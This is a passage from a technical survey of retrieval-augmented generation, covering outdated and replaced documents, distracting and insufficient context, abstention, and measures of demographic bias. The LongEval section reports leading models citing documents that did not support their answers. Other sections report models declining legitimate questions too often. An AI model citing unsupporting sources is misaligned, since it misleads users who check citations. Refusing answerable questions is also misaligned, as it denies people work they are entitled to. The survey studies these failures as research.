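Recency weighting is a milder form of preferring the newest. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, adds a term that shrinks with age to the similarity score:

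$$\text{score}=\alpha\cos(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\cdot 0.5^{\,\text{age}/h}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much similarity counts, and the half-life $h$ is the number of days it takes the age term to halve. Grofsky's defaults are $\alpha=0.7$ and $h=14$. A document dated today gets the full 0.3 for recency, a two-week-old document gets 0.15, and a year-old document gets almost nothing.

These defaults suit a stream of security alerts but would be useless for the landlord's rules. If the two versions were two and seven years old, both would get a recency score of about zero and tie again. With a half-life of two years, the newer version would score about 0.12 higher.

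Grofsky tested whether the newest relevant item reached the top ten results. The most realistic test used 4,500 published descriptions of software vulnerabilities and five requests, such as one for the latest vulnerabilities of a certain kind. Ranking by similarity alone succeeded for none of the five requests, the default settings for two, and a heavier weight on recency ($\alpha=0.3$) for three. The heavier weight also cut the share of on-topic results in the top ten from 84% to 68%. For one of the two requests that still failed, the newest relevant item ranked 2,173rd by similarity, and weighting recency raised it only to 104th.

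On a log of 849,579 computer logons, the method failed completely with its default settings and worked only with a half-life of three days. One test had only five requests and the other only two, so they show that the method is sensitive to its settings but are too small to give a reliable success rate.

The right rate of decay also depends on the subject. In *Chronofy* (2026), the best decay rate ranged from 0 for stable medical diagnoses, where age should not count, to 10 for political events. A corpus that mixes subjects would need several rates. Sorting by date alone does not help either, since *When Old Facts Return* (2026) notes that it can push relevant results down the list.

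Even a well-tuned decay rate doesn't solve the three hard cases. The formula would rank the current rule on blood samples above the one in force in March 2017, and a fresh copy of an error above the original correction. It would lower a retracted paper's score no faster than that of a sound paper of the same age.

### Filtering by date

A date filter removes documents before the search ranks them. Grofsky's system includes a simple one for questions about the past, which keeps only documents dated on or before the date in question. This excludes later rules but keeps earlier versions that had already expired. A filter on validity periods needs a start and end date for each document, and keeps only documents whose period includes the date in question.

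Prior and colleagues built such a filter for German statutes. It works in five steps:

1. A pattern-matching program finds the date of the events in the question.
2. The system discards every version of a legal paragraph that was not in force on that date.
3. The language model names the statute that applies.
4. The system finds the six passages whose embeddings are closest to the question. In a second variant, the model reads the statute's table of contents and picks paragraphs from it.
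5. The model answers from the full text of the chosen paragraphs.

The researchers tested it on 312 questions covering six statutes. In 115, the law had changed after the models' training data ended, and the new version governed the case. In 113, an older version governed it, as with the blood sample. The other 84 required several provisions together, at least one of them in an older version. A language model wrote 697 questions and answers, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them.

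The table gives the percentage of questions for which a second language model judged the legal outcome fully correct.

| Question type | Model | No documents | Web search | Date filter, embeddings | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after training | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| Older version governs | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
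| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| Several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
| | DeepSeek v3.2 | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

The date filter beat both web search and closed-book answers in every row. Closed-book answers did worse partly because the prompt told models to decline when they lacked information. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions where an older version applied.

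These percentages also overstate how well the models reason about law, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and a guess on those would be right about half the time. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases, but its reasoning was never fully correct. With the date filter, its reasoning was fully correct in 46–50% of cases.

Prior and colleagues also removed the date filter for some of the questions, which left an ordinary search. They report a "substantial drop in accuracy" but give no figure. The web search scores are only a rough substitute for that figure, because web search differs from the filtered system in other ways too. On a scale from 0 to 1, web search's average score was 0.20 to 0.24 higher for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. The filtered searches had no significant gap.

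Xu (2026) measured the difference in a small test, reported in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The test used invented company policies, each with four versions, and 60 questions about what a policy said on a past date. Similarity alone found the right version for 1.7% of the questions. Combining a recency term with a score that fell almost to zero outside a document's validity period raised this to 71.7%. Xu designed both the system and the test.

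A date filter works only if someone has recorded when each rule started and stopped applying. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of its past statutes, so Prior and colleagues used a private website. The question must also make clear which date it concerns, and their program only recognises dates written in the question. Fan and colleagues have a language model extract the date instead. However, search agents that weren't trained to include dates in their queries rarely did so.

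Some questions involve more than one date, such as how a carmaker's deliveries changed between 2012 and 2022. In *T-GRAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a model splits such a question into one for each year, answers each from that year's documents, and combines the answers.

### Version graphs

Unlike laws, which have dates, software manuals often have version numbers. These numbers don't always follow the order of release. For example, Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) therefore stores the versions of a document as a chain, from earliest to latest.

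To build the chain of versions, the system uses titles and version numbers to group the versions of each document and put them in order. It labels every chunk with its document and version, then records the changes between consecutive versions, using published lists of changes or comparing the texts. A language model classifies each question as being about the content of one version, the list of versions, or a change. For questions about content, the system searches only the chunks of the right version. For questions about a change, it looks up the change record.

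Change records can provide answers that aren't on any page. For example, one program's manual describes a certain feature in every version from 1.2.0rc6 onward, but not in the version before. No page lists when the feature was added, so searching the pages won't reveal it, but comparing the two versions will.

Stuhlmann and colleagues tested their own system, VersionRAG, on questions that language models wrote. On 869 questions about software manuals, VersionRAG got 84–94% right, depending on the language model, and ordinary embedding search got 34–58%. An earlier version of the paper gave 90% and 58%, figures that Xu repeats. On 547 questions about amended UK laws, VersionRAG got 68–75% right and embedding search got 21–26%. Most question types in both sets depend on the document version, so the gain on everyday questions would be smaller.

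Most of the gain came from the version labels. In a test with GPT-5.4 mini, the researchers kept the labels but removed the graph, so the system only filtered by document and version. It scored 85.5%, which was not statistically different from the 86.1% scored by the graph without change records. Ordinary search with the same model scored 40.5%, although it also split the documents differently. Adding change records to the graph raised the score to 94.4%. A developer whose users never ask what changed could therefore do nearly as well with a plain filter.

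The design assumes that versions follow one another in a single line. Software makers often maintain several lines at once and add a security fix to an old one after a newer one has come out, so "the previous version" can be ambiguous. The system also can't answer questions about what changed in a given period, such as the third quarter of 2023, because it doesn't link versions to dates. Missing versions make its answers less precise. With only 26% of the versions in the index, it named the exact version in which a feature changed for 20% of questions, down from 82%. But 85% of the time it still correctly identified which two of the remaining versions the change fell between.

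### Records of what replaced what

Web pages, emails and notes seldom have version numbers, but a system can still record that one fact has replaced another. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes how MemStrata, a commercial memory system for AI assistants, does this. MemStrata breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "landlord's notice", "minimum length" and "30 days". When a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system adds an end date to the old record and links it to the new one. It keeps the old record but leaves it out of ordinary searches.

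Yadav argues that similarity scores can't show whether a document still applies. Among 98 pairs of statements, those that contradicted each other had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, and those that meant the same thing averaged 0.80. Changing a number leaves more of a sentence unchanged than rewording it does.

The maker of MemStrata ran the published test, which used one 7-billion-parameter model and 90 questions about software facts that had changed once. MemStrata answered 95–100% correctly, depending on the kind of fact, while ordinary retrieval answered 20–43% correctly. Much of that gap arose because the model declined to answer when given two values. When the prompt required an answer, ordinary retrieval was right 63–85% of the time and gave the outdated value 15–40% of the time. MemStrata was right 93–100% of the time and gave the outdated value at most 3% of the time.

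The test sentences differed only in the changed value, which made them easy to break down. The replacement step worked about 97% of the time on these sentences, but about 44% of the time on messier text. MemStrata also assumes that statements became true in the order they arrived. If a colleague uploaded the old 30-day leaflet after the 60-day page, the system would retire the correct rule.

*When Old Facts Return* examines this problem using a similar memory system and an optional guard against restoring retired facts. Such a guard would need exceptions, because legislators sometimes bring back an earlier rule.

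MemStrata retires a fact only when a different value arrives, so a retracted paper's findings would stay active if nothing replaced them. In that case, the system has to get the end date from an outside list. Retraction Watch keeps a database of retracted papers, and OpenAlex, a free index of research, flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers that Gracia looked up in it. A system could check every paper it retrieves against such a list.

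Once there is a record that a document has been replaced, the system can pass this information to the model as a label. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of EU law and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, which is close to chance, and naming the law made no difference. When each passage had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, did so 65% of the time. This was an easy test because the labels practically told the models which passage to choose.

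### When the model has the new version

Finding the right version does not guarantee a complete answer. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes to recommendations in medical guidelines. They set up three conditions:

- The model received the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline.
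- It received only the old recommendation.
- It received only the clinical topic.

In all three conditions, the model had to state the current recommendation. Zeng and colleagues scored the answers for completeness only in the condition with new evidence, so the study does not show how much that evidence improved them.

Even with the new evidence, the 14 models included every clinically important part of the change in only 50.7% to 77.9% of answers. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers but included every clinically important part in 77.9%.

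An incomplete answer can still be safe, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct. But two physicians reviewed 300 answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, and found 144 incomplete, 61 of which they judged clinically wrong. A language model extracted the changes and graded the answers, and the physicians were slightly stricter than the grader.

Models left out a condition, such as which patients the advice covers, more often than they repeated outdated advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, while 41.5% were incomplete. An instruction to put the new evidence first cut outdated content to 4.3%, but the share of complete answers rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

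Ahmed and colleagues' models did far better with current documents, but those documents were only one line long. Real guideline updates contain more details that an answer could omit, and Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's answers were less likely to be complete when the new recommendation was longer.

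## Irrelevant documents

An accurate, up-to-date document can still lead to a wrong answer if it lacks the information needed to answer the question. If the housing adviser asks how much notice a landlord must give, a page on bicycle repair is a *random document*, which has no connection to the question. The page on notice periods for employees is a *distracting document*, which resembles the question but does not contain the answer. A page that says landlords must give notice in writing, but not how many days, is on topic but *insufficient*.

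Whether a model has enough information to answer depends on the whole prompt. A prompt that includes both the employee page and the 60-day rule is sufficient, even though the employee page is still distracting.

### Random documents

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) tested four small models from 2023 on 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt contained the Wikipedia passage with the answer, plus a varying number of other passages. The distracting passages were the retriever's top results that lacked the answer, and the random ones came from anywhere in a corpus of 21 million passages.

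The best-known results are for Llama 2 7B. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly when the passage with the answer came last, next to the question.

| Passages added | Distracting | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 56.1 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

Adding one distracting passage to the right one lowered the model's score by about 14 points. Adding one random passage lowered it by 8, but adding six or more caused no loss, and with 14 random passages the model did slightly better than with the right passage alone.

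The benefit of adding random passages depended on the model and on where the right passage was placed. When the right passage was as far as possible from the question, 18 random passages cut Llama 2's accuracy to 34.7%. When it was next to the question, four random passages raised MPT 7B's accuracy from 21.5% to 29.3%, while eight lowered Falcon 7B's from 43.3% to 37.0%.

The paper's summary reports a gain of "up to 35%" from adding random documents. That figure comes from a separate test with ordinary search results, in which Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly with four retrieved passages and 25.3% when the researchers added 15 random ones. The relative gain is about a third, but the absolute gain is only 6.6 percentage points. With a single retrieved passage, adding between one and five random ones lowered accuracy.

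Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words helped at least as much as adding random Wikipedia passages, so the benefit can't have come from the content of the extra text. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes concentrates its attention on too few words, and that extra text spreads it out.

Later tests on other models have not found the same benefit. *URAG* (2026) added 10 random documents to 10 retrieved ones in three tasks. Accuracy held up in the task the models already did well, but fell sharply in the other two for most of the RAG methods.

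Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, found even larger losses. They took 100 yes/no/maybe medical research questions for which the search had found relevant documents, and mixed in 20 unrelated documents. With keyword search, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 66% to 26%, below the 41% it scored without any documents. All five models tested, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters, scored lower with the unrelated documents than without any documents, under each of four search methods.

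With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to 10 points, but the pattern is too consistent to be chance. Most of the scores are below the 33% that random guessing would give, so the extra text seems to have pushed the models towards a particular wrong answer, perhaps "maybe", as well as hiding the evidence. Developers have no good reason to pad prompts with random text for models like these.

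### Distracting documents

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how distracting a passage is on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to answer from the passage or output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer wasn't there. The score is the probability that the model does not decline:

$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

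Here $q$ is the question and $p$ the passage. A score near 0 means that the model almost always declines, as it should. However, a model that ignores the instruction and answers from its training also gets a high score, even if the passage had no effect. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this inflates the scores of all passages for a question alike, so they use the measure mainly to compare passages for the same question.

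They then checked whether the score predicts wrong answers when the right passage is also in the prompt. The table shows what percentage of questions from Google users each model answered correctly with only the right passage, and how many percentage points it lost when the prompt also contained a distractor. Weak distractors are passages that scored below 0.2, and hard ones scored above 0.8.

| Model | Right passage only (%) | Loss with a weak distractor | Loss with a hard distractor |
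|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |

A single hard distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points, even though the answer was in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell almost as much as the 8B model's. One question asked which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B still gave that film as its answer.

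The same passages tended to distract the seven models, so a developer could probably use a small, cheap model to find the passages most likely to mislead a larger one.

A better search can return irrelevant text that does more harm. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages were more distracting the higher they ranked, and that adding a reranker made those in the top five more distracting. They argue that an irrelevant passage reaches the top of the list only by looking like an answer, so it can also mislead the model. Cuconasu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they switched to a retriever trained to reject near misses. Llama 2 scored 40.7% with one distracting passage from that retriever, compared with 42.8% with one from the original.

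These comparisons cover only the irrelevant passages. A stronger search also finds the right passage more often, so it can still give better answers, which is why *IRB* could report gains in correctness from reranking.

In a recent test, Yang and colleagues replaced the content of their documents with filler on the same subject, and average accuracy fell by 5 points or less for each of five models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped only from 99.7% to about 99.3%. But most of the filler documents very likely still gave away the answer, because Llama 3.1 8B scored between 89% and 97% with them and only 42.3% without any documents. The test therefore provides little evidence about distracting documents that lack the answer.

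### Ordinary search results

The experiments above used prompts that researchers had assembled on purpose. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, instead gave models whatever a search of Wikipedia returned, which is usually a mixture of useful and useless passages. They used 1,500 questions, two retrievers, between 5 and 100 passages, and three orders: the search's own ranking, the reverse and a random shuffle. They defined three tests:

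- *No-degradation rate:* how often the answer with documents is at least as good as the closed-book answer.
- *Retrieval size robustness:* how often the answer with a given number of documents is at least as good as with every smaller number tested.
- *Retrieval order robustness:* how little the quality of the answer changes when the same documents appear in a different order.

The formulas for the no-degradation rate (NDR) and order robustness (ROR) are:

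$$\text{NDR}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,k,o}\mathbb{1}\left[f(q,k,o)\ge f(q,0)\right]\qquad\text{ROR}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,k}\left(1-2\sigma_o\left[f(q,k,o)\right]\right)$$

Here $f(q,k,o)$ is the grade of the answer to question $q$ with $k$ documents in order $o$, and $f(q,0)$ is the closed-book grade. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, $\sigma_o$ is the standard deviation across the orders, and $Z$ is the number of cases in the sum. Size robustness is calculated like the NDR, but compares each answer with the answers given with fewer documents.

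All 11 models scored above 80% on all three tests, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. The others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four Llama 3 models, two Mistral models and two Command R models. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers can use retrieval without worrying much about the number or order of documents.

That conclusion is more reassuring than the scores justify. A question that a model gets wrong both with and without documents counts as a pass on the NDR. If a model answers half the questions correctly without documents and has an NDR of 90%, adding documents made it get one in five of those questions wrong. Order robustness scores also need careful interpretation. When answers are simply right or wrong and there are three document orders, a score of 90% means that the order decided whether the answer was right in about 11% of cases.

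Larger models sometimes scored lower on the NDR than smaller ones because they had more correct closed-book answers to lose. Mistral Large beat o3-mini closed-book, but with documents it scored below both o3-mini and its own closed-book result. On about 14% of the questions, it answered correctly closed-book but incorrectly with documents.

For most models, average accuracy rose with the number of documents, whereas Bennani and Moslonka found a slight loss with long prompts in one small model. Extra documents corrected some answers but made others wrong. Most models also did better with the highest-ranked passage last, next to the question, while GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with passages in the order the search returned.

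In a revised version of the study, Cao and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all scored above 75% overall. Questions that needed long answers were much harder, with a size robustness of only about 47%. This is partly because long answers are graded on a scale from 0 to 1, and even a tiny drop in the grade counts as a failure.

### When the documents cannot answer the question

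When the search doesn't find the answer, the model should decline to answer, which researchers call abstaining, unless it reliably knows the answer from training.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define documents as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from them, whether or not that answer is correct. By this definition, the outdated 30-day page is sufficient on its own. The 30-day and 60-day pages together are insufficient if they have no dates, because they contradict each other.

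A document can be relevant to a question without containing the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A page on the error's meaning and causes is highly relevant but does not name the laboratory.

The definition doesn't depend on knowing the correct answer, so a language model can apply it while the system is running. The model reads the question and the documents, lists the smaller questions it would have to settle, answers them, and labels the documents sufficient or insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text matched the human labels on 81% of the cases, and that method requires knowing the answer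 in advance.

In 52 of the 115 cases, the documents were insufficient. The table shows how the models responded to those, in percent.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |

On three larger sets of 452 to 500 questions each, models given insufficient documents tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined to answer, especially when a question required combining several facts.

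Adding documents also made models less likely to abstain. On one set of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% without documents and 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of that drop is welcome, because many of the documents contained the answer. Rashtchian and Juan give a more worrying figure for Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. However, the first percentage covers the whole set, while the second covers only the questions with insufficient documents, and those questions may be harder.

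Insufficient documents can still help. On the larger sets, the best models correctly answered 35–62% of questions whose documents were insufficient. They could answer some without the documents and guess others, such as yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the documents supplied a missing fact or clarified the question.

Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models decline to answer more often, but not always when they should. In *IRB*, leading models answered fewer questions correctly when the search had missed the right documents, but they often declined to answer instead of giving more wrong answers. In *MuninAI*, the Qwen models declined too often.

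*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a team's entry in an evaluation of scientific question answering, found that when the retrieved text was noisy, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly answered from their training and cited documents that did not support their claims. These answers still earned higher official scores than those of the team's own system, which declined to answer when the documents lacked the information. The higher-scoring models would be a poor choice for users who rely on citations to check answers.

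### Filtering, training and abstaining

One remedy is to remove irrelevant documents before the model answers. Removing a hard distractor would recover the 5.9 to 11.5 points that Amiraz and colleagues measured. But when Cao and colleagues had models pick out the relevant documents first and then answer from those alone, robustness did not improve. They suspect that real near misses are harder to spot than the artificial ones in earlier tests of the method. A filter can also discard the passage that contains the answer, as rerankers sometimes do.

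Cao and colleagues had more success putting the model's own closed-book answer into the prompt as a draft. This made the models more robust but also seemed to limit the best accuracy they could reach with documents.

Another remedy is to train the model on prompts that contain distracting passages. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions with five passages each. Half the prompts contained the right passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half contained only distracting ones. For comparison, they trained another copy on the top five passages from an ordinary search with a reranker. The table shows accuracy in percent on other questions from Google users.

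| Training | Right passage missing | Right passage present | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Reranked search results | 19.9 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| Highly distracting passages | 32.0 | 59.8 | 49.4 |

Compared with ordinary training, training with distracting passages raised accuracy by 12.1 points when the right passage was missing but lowered it by 3.4 points when that passage was present. The training rewarded correct answers and never "I don't know", so it taught the model to fall back on its own knowledge rather than abstain. A third of the test prompts were built in the same way as the training prompts, which probably favoured the model trained with distracting passages.

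Training a model to abstain is difficult. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, including 400 in which the researchers changed the answer to "I don't know" because the documents were insufficient. On questions that required several facts, the trained model abstained 2.2% of the time, compared with 11.8% for the untrained model, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

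A system can instead use a rule outside the model to decide whether to show the model's answer. The simplest rule is to withhold every answer based on insufficient documents. In the 52 cases above, this would have withheld 21 wrong answers and 5 right ones from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 8 wrong answers and 12 right ones from GPT-4o.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right, and withheld answers whose combined score fell below a threshold. They compared this with using the model's estimate alone, with both methods answering the same share of questions. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions, the combined score raised accuracy on those answers by more than 5 points. For Gemma 2 27B, the gain exceeded 10 points on one set of questions, but only at the strictest thresholds, and there was no gain on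 another set.

The drawback is that some questions go unanswered, about 30% in the Gemini example. A developer can set the threshold to suit the use, for instance by making it much stricter for medical advice than for creative writing.

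## What demographic bias means in a retrieval system

Even a current document that contains the answer can lead a system to treat some people worse than others, as the forum post about single parents might in the housing example.

Studies of this kind of unfairness use the word "bias" for four different things:

- *Stereotype bias* is a lean towards answers that match a stereotype when the evidence does not settle the question.
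- *Representation skew* means that one group appears more often than another in the retrieved documents or the answers.
- A *group accuracy gap* is a difference in how often answers are right for questions about, or from, different groups.
- An *identity-term effect* is a change in the documents or the answer when only a word for someone's identity changes.

A system can have one kind of demographic bias without the others. For example, a housing assistant might give every tenant the right notice period but, when asked which of two tenants probably paid late, pick the single parent. It would have a stereotype bias but no accuracy gap.

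### Stereotype bias

The usual test is *BBQ* (Bias Benchmark for QA; Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions, each about a scene with two people. In one scene, a girl and a boy stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The options are the girl, the boy and an answer such as "unknown". The question is *ambiguous* because nothing in the scene settles it, so "unknown" is correct.

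The *disambiguated* version adds the missing facts, for example that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing. The correct answer is then "the girl", which matches the stereotype. A companion version swaps the two children, so the correct answer goes against the stereotype.

Each scene also comes with the opposite question, who is good at maths. Without it, a model that always picks "the girl" would seem to hold a stereotype about girls and maths. Asking both questions cancels this effect, because "the girl" fits the stereotype for one question and contradicts it for the other.

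*KoBBQ* (2023), a Korean version of the test, introduced the score that many retrieval studies now use, called Diff-Bias. For ambiguous questions it is:

$$\text{Diff-Bias}=\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}-n_{\text{counter-stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and the denominator includes the "unknown" answers. The table shows three invented models, each given 100 ambiguous questions.

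| Model | Unknown | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Accuracy | Diff-Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% | 0.10 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 0 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0.10 |

Model B has a perfect Diff-Bias of 0 because its 80 guesses, made without any information about the people, followed and contradicted the stereotype equally often. Models A and C have the same score, but A guessed often and leaned slightly towards the stereotype, while C guessed rarely and always followed it. Diff-Bias cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy, so a highly accurate model always scores close to 0. *KoBBQ* therefore recommends reporting accuracy and Diff-Bias together.

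For disambiguated questions, Diff-Bias is accuracy when the facts fit the stereotype minus accuracy when they contradict it. A model that gets 90% right when the facts fit and 80% right when they contradict scores 0.10. Disambiguated questions also reveal when a model always answers "unknown". Such a model would get every ambiguous question right and have a Diff-Bias of 0 on both kinds, but it would get every disambiguated question wrong.

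Even a low score on both kinds of question is weak evidence of fairness. Parrish and colleagues warn that most categories contain only 25 scene templates, so a score near zero means only that the model showed no consistent bias in that small sample.

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) applies the test to retrieval by adding retrieved sentences to the prompt beside the scene. In one scene, a board meeting could not start because a man and a woman were late, and the model is asked which of them was the secretary. If the model answers "unknown" without documents but "the woman" when the prompt includes stereotyped sentences about women, retrieval has changed its answer without adding any evidence about these two people.

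A simpler measure is the share of stereotyped statements a model agrees with. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, gave models 1,000 such statements and asked for a yes or no with a short reason. Guesses in opposite directions cannot cancel out on this measure, so Model B could not look fair by guessing evenly. But the test does not also ask the opposite question, as BBQ does, so a model that tends to say yes to anything also scores badly.

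### Representation skew

When someone asks for a famous athlete who has broken several records, Simone Biles is a correct answer, and so are many male athletes. No single answer shows bias, but if a system names men for most such questions, its answers are skewed.

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measure this by averaging the difference between two groups over a set $S$ of answers or documents:

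$$b=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\left(b_1(s)-b_2(s)\right)$$

Here $b_1(s)$ is 1 if the item $s$ relates to the first group and 0 otherwise, and $b_2(s)$ is the same for the second group. The result is the first group's share minus the second's. If 30 of 100 answers name women and 70 name men, the skew is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. The formula applies to a corpus, retrieved documents, closed-book answers and answers with retrieval, so it can be used to compare the stages of one system.

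Kim and colleagues point out that measuring demographic bias differs from measuring stereotypes. Naming men for 70% of athletes doesn't demean women, and a system that does so could still have a bias score of 0 on BBQ.

A skew of 0 is a sensible target only for questions whose correct answers could come from either group. An accurate list of past popes would have a skew of −1 through no fault of the system. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) state this limit in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They also warn that a refusal adds 0 to the sum, so a system that refuses every question has a measured skew of 0.

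### Group accuracy gaps

Some studies check whether answers are equally correct for everyone. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, give the example of a request for an article on population trends in rural counties of the Great Plains. Most population studies concern larger places, so the search may find little on rural counties, or the model may rely on the documents about cities. Answers about rural places would then be worse.

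They define two standards. If $AC^{\text{rag}}(g)$ is the average accuracy for group $g$ with retrieval and $AC^{\text{llm}}(g)$ the closed-book accuracy, then for every pair of groups $g_i$ and $g_j$:

$$\text{equal accuracy:}\quad AC^{\text{rag}}(g_i)=AC^{\text{rag}}(g_j)$$

$$\text{equal improvement:}\quad AC^{\text{rag}}(g_i)-AC^{\text{llm}}(g_i)=AC^{\text{rag}}(g_j)-AC^{\text{llm}}(g_j)$$

Suppose a model answers 60% of city questions and 40% of rural questions correctly without documents. If retrieval raises these to 80% and 60%, both groups improve equally, but rural users are still 20 points behind. If retrieval raises both to 80%, the groups have equal accuracy, but rural questions gained twice as much. A system can achieve both equal improvement and equal accuracy only if the model was equally accurate for the two groups before retrieval. Otherwise, equal accuracy seems the better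 goal, since users depend on the answers they get.

Two other standards come from older work on automated decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, discuss both. Let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the system approves the loan, $Y=1$ that the applicant would repay it, and $A$ be the applicant's group, 0 or 1:

$$\text{demographic parity:}\quad \Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1)$$

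$$\text{equal opportunity:}\quad \Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0,Y=1)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1,Y=1)$$

Demographic parity requires a lender to approve applicants from both groups at the same rate. Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among applicants who would repay. Hardt and colleagues prefer equal opportunity, partly because a lender could meet demographic parity by approving reliable applicants from one group and unreliable ones from the other, as long as the rates matched.

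Studies of question answering redefine demographic parity and equal opportunity. In *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025), $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the answer is correct, and $Y=1$ means that the question can be answered. Demographic parity then means equal accuracy across groups on all questions, and equal opportunity means equal accuracy on the answerable ones.

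A system can meet equal opportunity and still fail demographic parity. At a hypothetical clinic, men and women each ask 100 questions, and the corpus covers 90 of the men's but only 60 of the women's. The system correctly answers 72 of the men's questions and 48 of the women's, all of them questions the corpus covers. It meets equal opportunity because it answers 80% of the covered questions correctly for each group, but it fails demographic parity because its overall accuracy is 24 points lower for women. This combination suggests that the corpus has too little on women's health.

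One measure of demographic bias can make a small gap in accuracy look large. In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) divide each group's correct answers by the total for all groups, then subtract one group's share from the other's. If a weak system gets 6 of 100 questions right for one group and 2 of 100 for another, the accuracy gap is 4 percentage points. By this formula, the gap is 6/8 − 2/8, or 50 points.

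### Identity-term effects

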